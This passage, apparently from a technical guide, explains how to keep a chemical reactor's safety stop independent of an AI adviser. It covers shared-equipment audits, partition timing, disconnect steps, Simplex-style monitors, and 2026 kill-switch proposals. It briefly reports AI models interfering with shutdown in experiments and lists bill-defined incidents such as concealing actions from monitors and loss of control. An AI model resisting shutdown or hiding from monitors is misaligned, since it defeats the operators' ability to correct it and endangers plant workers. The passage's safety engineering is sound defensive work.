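The audit can start with a list in IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on the American committee for the standard, goes through the list in the company's podcast. It covers processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. The list is meant for checking protections within the ordinary control system, but the same items can link an AI adviser to a stop. An audit for an AI adviser should also cover power, clocks and people.

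| Shared item | Failure it allows | Sign that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A thermometer reads low, so the adviser recommends more feed and the trip doesn't act | Two readings match exactly, including the noise | A separate sensor and input module for the trip |
| Power supply | A fault in the adviser's computer cuts power to the standby coolant pump's start circuit | The start circuit goes dead when someone switches off the adviser's supply | Separate supplies and fuses |
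| Network | Heavy traffic from the adviser delays a stop message | Stop messages arrive later when testers load the network | A hardwired stop or a separate network |
| Processor | The adviser uses up memory or processor time, and the stop program runs late | The slowest responses get slower under full load | A separate logic solver |
| Clock | A wrong time signal makes an old "run permitted" message look new | The stop behaves differently when testers shift the time by an hour | Timers that run on the stop path's own clock |
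| Software library | One bug crashes both programs | Both lists of software components contain the same library | Different, simpler software in the stop, or a relay without any |
| Configuration tool | An engineer who means to change the adviser's limits changes the trip point | One workstation can open both projects | A workstation used only for the safety system |
| Account | An attacker who takes over the adviser can also reset the stop | The adviser's permissions include commands to the safety controller | A separate account that can only read |
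| Maintenance staff | A technician sets two thermometers wrongly with the same faulty instrument | Both records show the same name, date and instrument | Different technicians and reference instruments |

Drawings show what the designers intended, so somebody also has to trace the cables and run the load tests on the finished plant while the reactor is shut down.

The stop path's own equipment may contain AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that some plant devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. They advise owners to ask suppliers for a list of each product's software components and to agree on when operators can switch the AI features off. In a sensor or controller in the stop path, those features should normally stay off.

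Many control systems have a backup controller that takes over if the first fails. Kenexis explains that under IEC 61511 the backup does not count as independent, because the two controllers share parts such as the circuit board that connects them and the mechanism that switches between them. If the first controller fails in a way its diagnostics miss, the backup never takes over.

### Physical, logical and organisational separation

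Two thermometers with their own cables are physically separate. Two programs on one computer can only be logically separate, meaning that barriers in the software or the chip keep each out of the other's memory and settings. Systems are organisationally separate when different people maintain them, using different procedures and documents. A plant can have one kind of separation without the others. If the same technician sets both thermometers to read 15 °C too low, both will be wrong even though their cables are separate.

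*Integrated and Separate* (2017), from the industry group the 61508 Association, gives guidance on four ways to arrange control and safety systems. An AI adviser usually connects to the control system, so the arrangement determines what lies between the adviser and the stop.

| Arrangement | What control and safety share | What separates the adviser from the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, workstation or logic solver | No data connection exists |
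| Interfaced | A simple data link | The link accepts only certain signals |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | Firewalls and access rights |
| Common | The logic solver | Barriers inside one controller |

Air-gapped systems often come from different suppliers, so they have different design teams by default. In the integrated and common arrangements, one team may engineer, modify and maintain both systems. The 61508 Association therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate design teams.

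Even a simple data link can carry resets and bypasses, which an adviser must never be able to send. According to Kenexis, control systems routinely send both to the safety system. At A2, where the adviser writes settings to the control system without approval, a single wrong permission could let it send a reset as well. A reset button wired straight to the safety controller removes that route, and a key switch does the same for bypasses.

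### Whether partitions on one computer are enough

Running the adviser and the stop on one computer saves space and wiring, which matters in a vehicle or a robot. A *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, can give each program its own *partition*. Texas Instruments (2023) summarises IEC 61508 as requiring designers to show that programs on one computer do not interfere dangerously with each other in space, by overwriting each other's memory, or in time, by delaying each other's work.

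Programs that share hardware are easier to separate in memory than in timing. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, explain that hypervisors with fixed partitions keep memory separate but can't fully guarantee timing, because the partitions still share a cache, the main memory and the bus. They measured delays caused by part of the isolation hardware itself, the unit that restricts which memory each device can access. This unit stores recent address translations in a small cache, which held 64 entries on the board they tested. When devices competed for this cache, small data transfers took up to 1.79 times as long.

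Reserving processor time only partly isolates programs that share a computer. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) describes a car computer that runs chassis control, camera processing and entertainment side by side. A scheduler can guarantee the chassis program its share of processor time in every 10-millisecond cycle, but the caches, memory controllers and input-output buses need their own hardware partitions.

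An ordinary test can miss these delays. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image-recognition network on the main processor of a small Nvidia computer, with a deadline of 100 milliseconds (ms) per image. The network took 14.5 ms on average when the machine was otherwise idle. When other programs loaded the processor, memory, disk and radio, the average rose to 104 ms, and the slowest 1% of images took more than 165 ms. The network's answers did not change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the slowdown. Average times can also hide missed deadlines. At 25% processor load, the average was only 33.4 ms, but the slowest 1% of images took more than 111 ms.

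On the same computer's graphics processor, the network took about 11 ms whatever the load. That seems to favour giving the AI its own processor on a shared chip. However, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) compares three ways of dividing a graphics processor among programs and finds that only one, Nvidia's MIG, gives strong guarantees for both computation and memory. Isolation is particularly weak on low-power computers such as the Jetson Orin Nano, the type Swami used. Swami's two versions of the network also used different software and numerical precision, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the separate processor.

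Designers can instead accept that the stop program may run late and make lateness trigger a stop. Perez, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *A safety concept for a wind power mixed-criticality embedded system*, planned a wind-turbine controller in which overspeed protection shares a four-core processor with supervision and communication software. They judged the spatial separation between partitions adequate but concluded that load in one partition could still affect timing in another. Two watchdog timers, each with its own clock, guard against this. If the diagnostics detect a serious timing fault, they stop restarting the watchdog, which then resets the computer. The safety relays open and bring the turbine to its safe state. An overloaded processor can therefore interrupt electricity production but shouldn't endanger anyone.

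This works only where losing the computer leaves the plant safe. On the reactor, a reset would cut power to the solenoid and shut the feed. But it could also keep the standby coolant pump from starting, unless the circuit starts the pump whenever the computer's signal disappears.

A slowdown like the one Swami measured would hardly matter on the reactor. If the logic solver took 7.2 seconds instead of 1, the margin at the highest feed rate would fall from 49 seconds to about 43. But a warehouse robot at full speed travels 33 cm during a 165 ms calculation.

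The reactor would gain little from partitions anyway, because a separate safety relay takes up almost no room. The evidence for a partition also has to be kept up to date. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, advise carmakers to reassess their safety assumptions whenever a model or the system's configuration changes. With a separate relay, most updates to the adviser would not affect that part of the safety case. Partitions make more sense in a vehicle, provided that an independent watchdog triggers a stop when a deadline is missed and that stopping is safe.

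### What the standards require of shared equipment

IEC 61508 allows control and safety functions to share a computer. As Perez and colleagues explain, designers must show that the two are unlikely enough to fail together to satisfy the highest safety integrity level (SIL) involved. Without that evidence, everything on the computer has to meet that level.

IEC 61511 has a similar rule. If any hardware or software in a safety system could harm a safety function, engineers must treat it as part of the safety system and build it to the highest SIL it can affect. This rule would apply to an adviser on a shared controller if the adviser could delay the trip. Since nobody has adequate methods for building an opaque learned model to a SIL, the owner would have to remove the adviser. Keeping the adviser independent of the trip lets the owner use it even though it could never qualify as safety equipment.

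The standard requires less separation than many people assume. The safety system must be separate from the control system "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised", and a note allows them to share devices if a control failure can't disable the safety function. But Marszal says on the Kenexis podcast that he sees virtually no reason to combine the two. If they were combined, engineers would have to put every setpoint change through the formal approval process for safety changes, which would generally make the plant impossible to run. An A2 adviser that changes setpoints all day would make this problem worse.

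According to extracts from IEC guidance published by Omron, IEC 61508 requires the risk analysis to assume that an ordinary control system outside the safety standards fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Engineers also have to identify all the system's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures. Nobody can list every bad recommendation a learned model might make, so it is safer to assume that the adviser may send any combination of settings within its limits, and to check that the stop can handle the worst one.

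IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction analysts can credit to the ordinary control system. Kenexis explains that one protection in that system counts for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and that only one counts if the control system caused the problem. Bad settings from an adviser reach the reactor through the control system, so analysts should treat them as problems the control system caused. Analysts then couldn't credit both an automatic feed cutback and an operator alarm that run in that system.

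Keeping the stop path independent of the AI relies on an analysis of that independence. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) asked how anyone establishes that such an analysis "is done well". No standard can fully settle that question, which is a good reason to choose designs that need little analysis. For example, if the AI and the stop path use separate thermometers, an auditor can trace both cables in an afternoon.

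### The case for integration

Many plants already share sensors and valves between their control and safety systems, according to Emerson, which sells integrated systems. Sharing means fewer devices to buy, less wiring, simpler piping and sometimes fewer leaks. With integrated products, engineers also have fewer custom links to program, test and maintain between different makers' equipment.

Some of the arguments for putting both functions in one controller are about safety. The 61508 Association notes that doing so can improve fault detection. The maker of an integrated product also addresses shared faults explicitly, and an outside certifier checks the result, whereas buying from two suppliers gives only implicit assurance against such faults.

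Today's caution about AI could prove as temporary as earlier caution about computers in safety systems. In the 1980s, many engineers opposed using computers there because software was harder to check than relays, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Computers then brought better diagnostics and a way to monitor the response times of safety functions.

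However, the engineers of the 1980s were right about the risks. Industry spent years developing methods to control them, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. No such methods exist yet for opaque learned models.

Sharing hardware between the control and safety systems may save less than it seems to. Kenexis finds that separate hardware usually costs less than the analysis needed to justify sharing it. The company sells such analyses, which makes its advice more persuasive. Integration also increases security risks, because a shared engineering workstation gives an attacker a way from the control system to the safety system. The attackers behind the Triton malware used a safety system's workstation in 2017. A certificate for an integrated product can't cover an AI adviser that the owner connects later.

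The best compromise for the reactor is to share information but not the equipment the stop needs. The safety system should have its own sensors, logic solver and workstation, but it can send its readings and diagnostics to the adviser and the operators' screens, which keeps much of the benefit of integration.

### How an adviser can weaken the stop indirectly

An adviser with no access to the stop's equipment can still affect it through the people and settings around it.

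Suppose the AI adviser is allowed to adjust a reactor's alarm limits to reduce nuisance alarms. A filter in the coolant line starts to clog, and the flow falls by one percentage point a minute. If the adviser has lowered the alarm limit from 80% of normal flow to 60%, the operators lose 20 minutes of warning. The automatic trips still work, but the operators have much less chance of stopping the reactor before the trips are needed. The adviser should only propose new alarm limits, and an engineer should check each one against the time the operators need.

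Maintenance scheduling is riskier because its effects stay hidden. CISA and ASD's ACSC use a generator as their example of predictive maintenance and warn that wrong predictions could lead to premature replacement. For a stop path, doing maintenance too late is worse. The feed valve rarely has to close fully, so its records contain few failures, and a model might predict that it needs less testing. If the interval between tests grows from one year to three, a hidden fault can last three times as long. The adviser may bring a test forward but must not be able to postpone one.

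An adviser can also filter what operators see. If it condenses 40 alarms into one sentence, it may leave out a warning about low stirrer torque. The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without AI. Readings and alarms from the stop path should therefore also appear on a plain display that the adviser can't change.

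Language models can also draft safety logic. A draft might contain a trip that clears itself once the mixture cools, which would look tidy but let the feed restart automatically. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation first may check the code against that explanation instead of the specification. If the same model also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. An engineer should write the tests from the specification before looking at the draft.

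If an AI agent has write access to the stop's software, the stop isn't independent of the agent, even if the agent has never used that access. One mistaken or malicious instruction could raise the trip point or delete the trip. A rule that a person must approve each change doesn't prevent this if the agent's account can make changes without approval. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so an agent's good record doesn't justify leaving the access in place. The agent can work on a copy of the program instead. An engineer then loads the approved version from the safety workstation after turning a key switch on the controller, which blocks changes at all other times.

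### What the CISA guidance leaves open

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners supports several of these measures. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant that an attacker could use. They recommend one-way transfer when data goes to business networks. They also advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where an AI updates control logic, they want points at which a person can step in. A safety threshold or a reading from another sensor could trigger that intervention.

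One-way data flow suits an adviser at A0 or A1. In the ENEOS trial, for example, operators typed accepted settings into the control system, so the AI needed no connection for sending commands. At A2 the settings still have to reach the plant, but the guidance doesn't cover how they should get there or which commands the plant should reject.

The advice to provide a way back to conventional or manual control is mostly about how an AI can fail without disrupting operations, which is what an adviser disconnect is for. The agencies give no test for whether a process stop is separate from the AI, and they set no SIL, maximum response time or rule for resetting a stop. The technical standards they single out are three documents on AI security, and do not include IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

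They also suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators' processes mature. That might work for deciding when to disconnect the adviser. But if an owner applied it to the reactor's temperature trip, it would replace a fixed limit that anyone can check with a judgement about what is normal. The guidance is voluntary, so owners who want a requirement they can test still have to take it from the functional-safety standards.

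### Auditing the reactor

The reactor passes most of the audit. The trip has its own logic solver and workstation, the reset is a physical button, and the adviser's account has read-only access to the safety system. The standby coolant pump's start circuit stays live when a technician switches off the adviser's power supply.

The feed valve is a known exception, because the ordinary controller and the trip both use it. If it sticks open, it could overfeed the reactor and also prevent the trip from cutting off the feed. Kenexis warns about the same problem in a vessel with one outlet valve for both control and shutdown. The owner can justify the shared valve only because the trip also stops the feed pump, and only if a test shows that nothing flows through the stopped pump. Otherwise, the reactor needs a second shut-off valve.

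The drawings show separate temperature signals, one for the controller and adviser and one for the trip. In the plant's records, though, the two readings agree to a tenth of a degree for a month, and even their noise matches. Two separate thermometers would not match so closely. A technician traces the cables and finds a signal splitter that sends one thermometer's reading to both systems. Such splitters are the traditional way to share a sensor, according to Emerson.

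Relying on this one thermometer breaks the rule about single faults. If it reads 15 °C too low, the trip doesn't act until the mixture is 15 °C above the trip point. The coolant-flow trip may not help, because the controller can reduce the cooling while the flow stays within its normal range. An operator who checks the adviser's recommendation against the temperature on the screen sees the same wrong reading.

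According to Kenexis, to keep the arrangement, the owner would need a calculation showing that dangerous failures of the sensor and everything connected to it occur less often than the tolerable frequency of the accident. General agreement that the reactor is "safe enough" isn't sufficient. The tolerable frequency of a runaway reaction would be a very demanding target for one thermometer.

The better remedy is a second thermometer for the trip, with its own sleeve, cable and input module. The controller and adviser can keep the old one. The safety system should compare the two readings and raise an alarm if they differ by more than, say, 3 °C, which would reveal a slow drift long before it reached 15 °C. A difference between the readings must never cancel the trip. Using a different type of sensor, and a different technician to calibrate it, makes it less likely that both will be wrong at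 the same time. The same deposits could still coat both sleeves and slow both readings without making them differ, so technicians also need to inspect the sleeves.

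## What runs the plant after the AI is disconnected

Disconnecting the AI adviser leaves the reactor running, so the operator or a fallback controller has to take over at once, starting from whatever state the adviser left the reactor in.

### The disconnect, step by step

Suppose the adviser works at A2, without approval, and has asked for more feed. The controller is raising the feed from 60% of its maximum to 80% over 10 minutes. After 4 minutes, at 68%, an operator who can find no reason for the increase disconnects the adviser. Five things should then happen:

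1. Block new advice. The switch cuts the path between the adviser and the controller, so it works even if the adviser has frozen. On an A1 system it also clears any recommendations waiting on the screen, because somebody might approve one later by mistake.
2. Cancel or finish the actions under way. The controller has already accepted the increase and will carry on to 80% unless the disconnect cancels it.
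3. Restore known settings. Nobody ever chose 68%, and the earlier 60% may date from a cooler morning. Engineers should work out a conservative set in advance, such as 50% feed with cooling to match.
4. Transfer control without a jump in the controller's output.
5. Tell the operator who is in control.

Engineers call the fourth step *bumpless transfer*. If the fallback controller has been idle with its output at 30%, the feed drops abruptly from 68% to 30% when it takes over. To prevent this, the idle controller keeps copying the current feed, so that its first command matches the adviser's last one. It then moves gradually to its own settings, taking 3 minutes to go from 68% to 50% at 6 percentage points a minute. The cooling has to be reduced along with the feed, or the mixture gets too cold.

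For the fifth step, the display should show the source of the settings the controller is actually using. The switch position isn't enough, because a switch can move without the transfer succeeding. Operators also need to know which jobs they now have to do. If the adviser used to lower the feed every afternoon as the cooling water warmed up, somebody has to do that by hand or confirm that the fallback settings allow for the warmer water.

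The temperature trip stays active throughout and can shut the feed at any step.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted one behind it

An operator may notice a problem too late. The *Simplex architecture* makes the switch automatic. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace it to a method for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Synergistic Simplex, which lets AI hold back a car's emergency stop, is a recent variant. The basic design has three parts:

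- an untrusted controller that performs well, such as a neural network
- a safe controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the equipment

Simplex is attractive because its safety argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes Simplex as the safety layer for vehicles and robots that use language models and similar systems.

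The argument fails if the safe controller takes over in a state it can't handle. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the process back to normal without harm along the way. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the process is still in this region.

### Why the switch has to come early

The reactor's heat balance shows how early the fallback controller must take over. Heat production doubles with every 10 °C of warming, but heat removal grows only in proportion to the temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant, which is normally 10 °C. Suppose the fallback controller can make the coolant 10 °C colder. If the mixture has already warmed by 20 °C, the gap becomes 40 °C, and heat removal and production are both four times normal. Beyond this edge of the recoverable region, the mixture keeps heating up even with the colder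 coolant, and only a process stop might still prevent the accident.

A monitor that switched at 20 °C would act too late, because the colder coolant doesn't arrive immediately. If bad settings warm the mixture by 2 °C a minute, it can warm by up to 2 °C between the monitor's once-a-minute checks, and by another 4 °C during the 2 minutes the colder coolant takes to fill the jacket.

| Monitor switches at | Warming when colder coolant arrives | Heat production (normal = 1) | Heat removal (normal = 1) | Result |
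|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | up to 18 °C | 3.5 | 3.8 | The mixture cools |
| 14 °C | up to 20 °C | 4.0 | 4.0 | On the edge |
| 18 °C | up to 24 °C | 5.3 | 4.4 | The mixture keeps heating |

The limit therefore has to be below 14 °C, with a margin for thermometer error. It also depends on how fast the adviser's settings could warm the mixture. At 4 °C a minute, the allowance would double to 12 °C and the limit would have to be below 8 °C.

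The region can also shrink while the mixture's temperature stays normal, because warmer cooling water reduces what the fallback controller can do. A monitor that reads only the mixture's temperature would not detect this, so its limit should also depend on the coolant temperature.

### The pendulum and the rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems to test the approach on real equipment. One balances a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motorised arm. A small neural network trained in simulation sends the motor a new command every 4 milliseconds. The safe controller is a standard formula that multiplies the errors in the angles and speeds by fixed numbers.

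Every 2 ms, the monitor combines the two angles and two speeds, written as a vector *x*, into a single index, *x*ᵀ*Px*. The matrix *P* describes an ellipsoid, calculated in advance, that should fit inside the recoverable region. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over at 1, and the network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching between the two. The monitor also treats a late command from the network as a failure.

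When the experimenters gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards a fall. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip through the network and back took 3.976 ms, leaving only 0.024 ms to spare.

A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could move the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction, partly to save computing time. They say this never caused a problem in their experiments and that their ellipsoid is a cautious estimate. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a reactor's owner would need either the prediction or an allowance like the one in the table.

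The other system is a small rover that drives itself along a corridor about 20 metres long. No equation covers everything that might go wrong in a corridor, so the monitor uses distances from a laser scanner. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and finally stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again.

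When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the box triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more and the speed limits took effect on the bends, but the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

The simulated attack also tested an assumption behind the design, perhaps by accident. The experimenters had made the protected zones at the sides smaller than the one in front, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. One successful run doesn't show that the smaller zones are safe at the higher speed.

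### Simulation margins were too small

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the allowance can become outside a simulation. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. The monitor predicted where the untrusted controller's next command would take the robot, and switched if no safe controller could recover from there. As a test fault, the experimenters reversed the untrusted controller's steering.

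They varied how far ahead the monitor looked, in steps of 50 ms. They tested the system in an idealised simulation, in a more realistic Gazebo simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the physical robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path.

| Look-ahead | Idealised simulation | Gazebo | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
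| 10 steps (0.5 s) | – | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, one step kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the physical robot strayed more than 11 metres. Ten steps looked sufficient in the Gazebo simulator, and on the physical robot they failed only when it had two safe controllers and went straight to the faster one, which can recover from fewer states. The physical trials also included tighter curves than the simulated circle, so part of the difference comes from harder tests.

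The mathematical proof of recovery is correct, but only for a simplified robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond at once. The extra steps are a correction the experimenters found by trial, and Jäger and colleagues hope to replace it by including slip and delays in the proof.

A neural network later drove the robot around an urban track with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence for that setting, since 10 steps had failed and nobody had tried 12 on the circles.

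The reactor's owner can't provoke a runaway to find the right margin, but could use a batch of warm water to measure how long the colder coolant takes to arrive and how far the thermometer lags. If the coolant took 4 minutes instead of the assumed 2, the limit would have to drop from 14 °C to 10 °C.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Operators still vetted and carried out its recommendations, which took a lot of their time. In August 2018, the companies announced that a newer version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the ones that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits.

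The AI that controlled the data centre's cooling ran in the cloud, but the local control system checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time. If the AI broke a safety limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to the rules that had run the cooling before the AI did.

A fallback like this makes the decision to disconnect easy, because the servers stay cool and the operator pays more for energy. Google reported average savings of about 30% under direct control, so going back to the old rules would increase cooling energy by roughly 43%.

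In 2022, engineers from Google and DeepMind reported smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, from live trials at two other facilities, carried out with the building-equipment company Trane. These figures measure energy saved while the AI is in control, so they don't show how well the fallback works.

### A manual fallback that crews could not operate

The Boeing 737 MAX had both a disconnect and a manual fallback, but the fallback could be physically impossible to use. Its MCAS software, which was conventional rather than AI, could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the airflow.

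On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew used the cut-out switches, as Boeing's procedure required. This cut power to the stabiliser's motor, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser and the pilots had to move it with a hand wheel and cables. But the engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying so fast, and its stabiliser was so far out of position, that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn.

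Ethiopia's accident investigators recorded that the first officer tried the manual trim and said it was not working. About two and a half minutes after the cut-out, the crew apparently restored the electric power. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The disconnect worked, but by then the crew could no longer recover the aircraft with the hand wheel. Boeing had mentioned in a note to its procedure that pilots could use the electric motor to relieve the forces before switching it off. The fallback depended on that order, so the instruction belonged among the main steps.

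On the 737 MAX, either cutoff switch disabled the pilots' electric stabiliser controls along with the autopilot's commands. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the autopilot's commands and left the pilots' electric controls working. A reactor would have the same fault as the MAX if the operators' remote valve controls ran on the adviser's server. After disconnecting the adviser, someone would have to turn the coolant valve by hand, perhaps next to an overheating vessel. After a disconnection, operators need to keep every powered control that doesn't depend on the adviser, and designers should check the remaining manual work under the worst conditions in which someone might have to do it.

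### When nothing can simply stop

An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so after a disconnect something has to fly it until it lands. A hospital ventilator likewise has to keep a patient breathing until staff connect another one.

The reactor's feed valve only needs to close once, in 15 seconds, but an aircraft's fallback controller may need to work for three hours. If the controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure during those three hours is about 0.03%, on top of the chance that it fails to take over at all. Designers may therefore need a second fallback, and disconnecting the AI should never cut off the first one's sensors or power.

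Individual actions can also be dangerous to abandon, even on equipment that can stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic, meaning that they don't happen all at once, and that stopping midway can create its own risks. Suppose an AI loses its authority while a warehouse robot is placing a pallet on a high shelf:

| When authority ends | Approved exit |
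|---|---|
| Before the robot lifts the pallet | Stay where it is |
| While the robot carries the raised pallet | Stop moving, then lower the pallet to the floor if the space is clear |
| When the pallet is halfway onto the shelf | Finish placing it, withdraw the forks and stop |
| When a person enters the danger area, at any point | Use the safety stop, which has to hold the load |

The last row differs from the others because withdrawing authority is not itself a hazard, so the robot usually has time to finish properly. Gill-Lakhowal adds that a safe action can still be unauthorised. Finishing the placement may be safe, but somebody has to have approved it beforehand as an exit.

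Existing standards may supply some of these exits. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, both distinguish holding a process from aborting it. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these standards cover every action, and recording how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator and who approved the exit.

The plant has to complete the switch away from AI-advised operation without the AI's help. Suppose an AI changes a reactor's feed from one storage tank to another by sending four separate valve commands. If it is disconnected after the second, both tanks may be open to the same pipe. It is safer for the AI to request the whole changeover and let the local controller carry it out, because the controller can then finish or reverse it alone.

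### When somebody outside switches off the model

Someone outside the plant may disconnect the adviser. If the model runs in a supplier's data centre, the supplier can turn it off, and a government can order the supplier to do so.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, writes that the government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber-security incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary. A plant whose AI adviser depended on one of these general-purpose models would have lost that adviser for a reason unrelated to the plant.

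*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a shutdown might block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader shutdowns cause more disruption to others. A plant that kept its fallback controller in the same data centre as its AI adviser could lose both, so the fallback belongs on site.

Running the model on site doesn't necessarily prevent an outside shutdown either. In Hall (2026), *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could require a permission message every minute and stop working without one. If chips in plant computers worked this way, a broken internet connection would stop the adviser within about a minute. The plant could tolerate losing the adviser but not a logic solver, so a logic solver should never use such a chip.

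### The proposals of 2026

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It was still in committee in mid-September. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security could later change these definitions.

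These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the department could order them to take proportionate action, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
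- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of a loss of control include an AI that disobeys its operator in matters of critical infrastructure and one that changes operating rules or safety restrictions without permission. If an adviser built on a covered model deliberately raised its own feed limit, that might lead to an order that affects every other customer of the model.

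California hasn't gone as far. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order doesn't yet require a shutoff. Four experts will advise on the recommendations it calls for (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). One proposal under consideration would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, the most capable ones. Another would place independent reviewers inside the companies to check their safety work.

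### What an outside shutdown means for a plant

Under the federal bill, most plant owners would not have to build a switch, because they don't sell AI to others. Their suppliers might not be covered either. A model like the one at ENEOS, trained for a single tower, would fall far below the cost threshold. But a small supplier whose adviser relies on a large company's language model would lose service, along with the model's other users, if that model were shut off.

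Plants would get little warning under the bill. A company must notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", but only after it receives an order. The first sign at the reactor could be that the AI adviser's output stops. At that point the supplier has completed at most the first of the five disconnect steps. The controller may still be raising the feed towards 80%, and nobody has restored known settings or told the operator. The plant's own equipment has to detect the loss of output and carry out the remaining steps.

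The adviser could also be off for a week, even if the company's appeal succeeds. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department then has five days to decide. Under the bill, the request "does not stay such order", so the model remains off in the meantime. If a plant had to return to ENEOS's old routine of adjusting valves every 15 minutes, it would need 672 rounds of adjustments over that week, and enough people who still knew how to make them.

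The bill's milder measures could cause problems that are harder to notice. It asks the department to consider slowing a model down before shutting it off, but a slow adviser may send settings that are already out of date. An expiry time on each recommendation would keep the controller from using them. The department would also consider moving users to an earlier version of the model. The reactor's adviser would then keep sending plausible settings, but from a version the plant might never have tested. The supplier should have to send the version number with every recommendation, so that the controller can disconnect the adviser when the number changes.

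Another listed measure is to move dependent operations to a backup system, and the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Neither provision gives a plant a backup, so an owner who wants one has to build it. The owner should assume that the order will come during a batch, on a hot afternoon, with the feed at its highest permitted rate.

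## Calculating and testing the stop path's reliability

A disconnect and a good fallback controller should keep most problems from reaching the reactor's process stop, but the stop still has to work when they don't. Engineers use a few short formulas to estimate the chance that the stop will fail, and then test the equipment. An AI adviser doesn't change the formulas, but it can change how often the stop has to act, which affects the accident rate as much as the chance of failure does.

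### From failure rate to PFD

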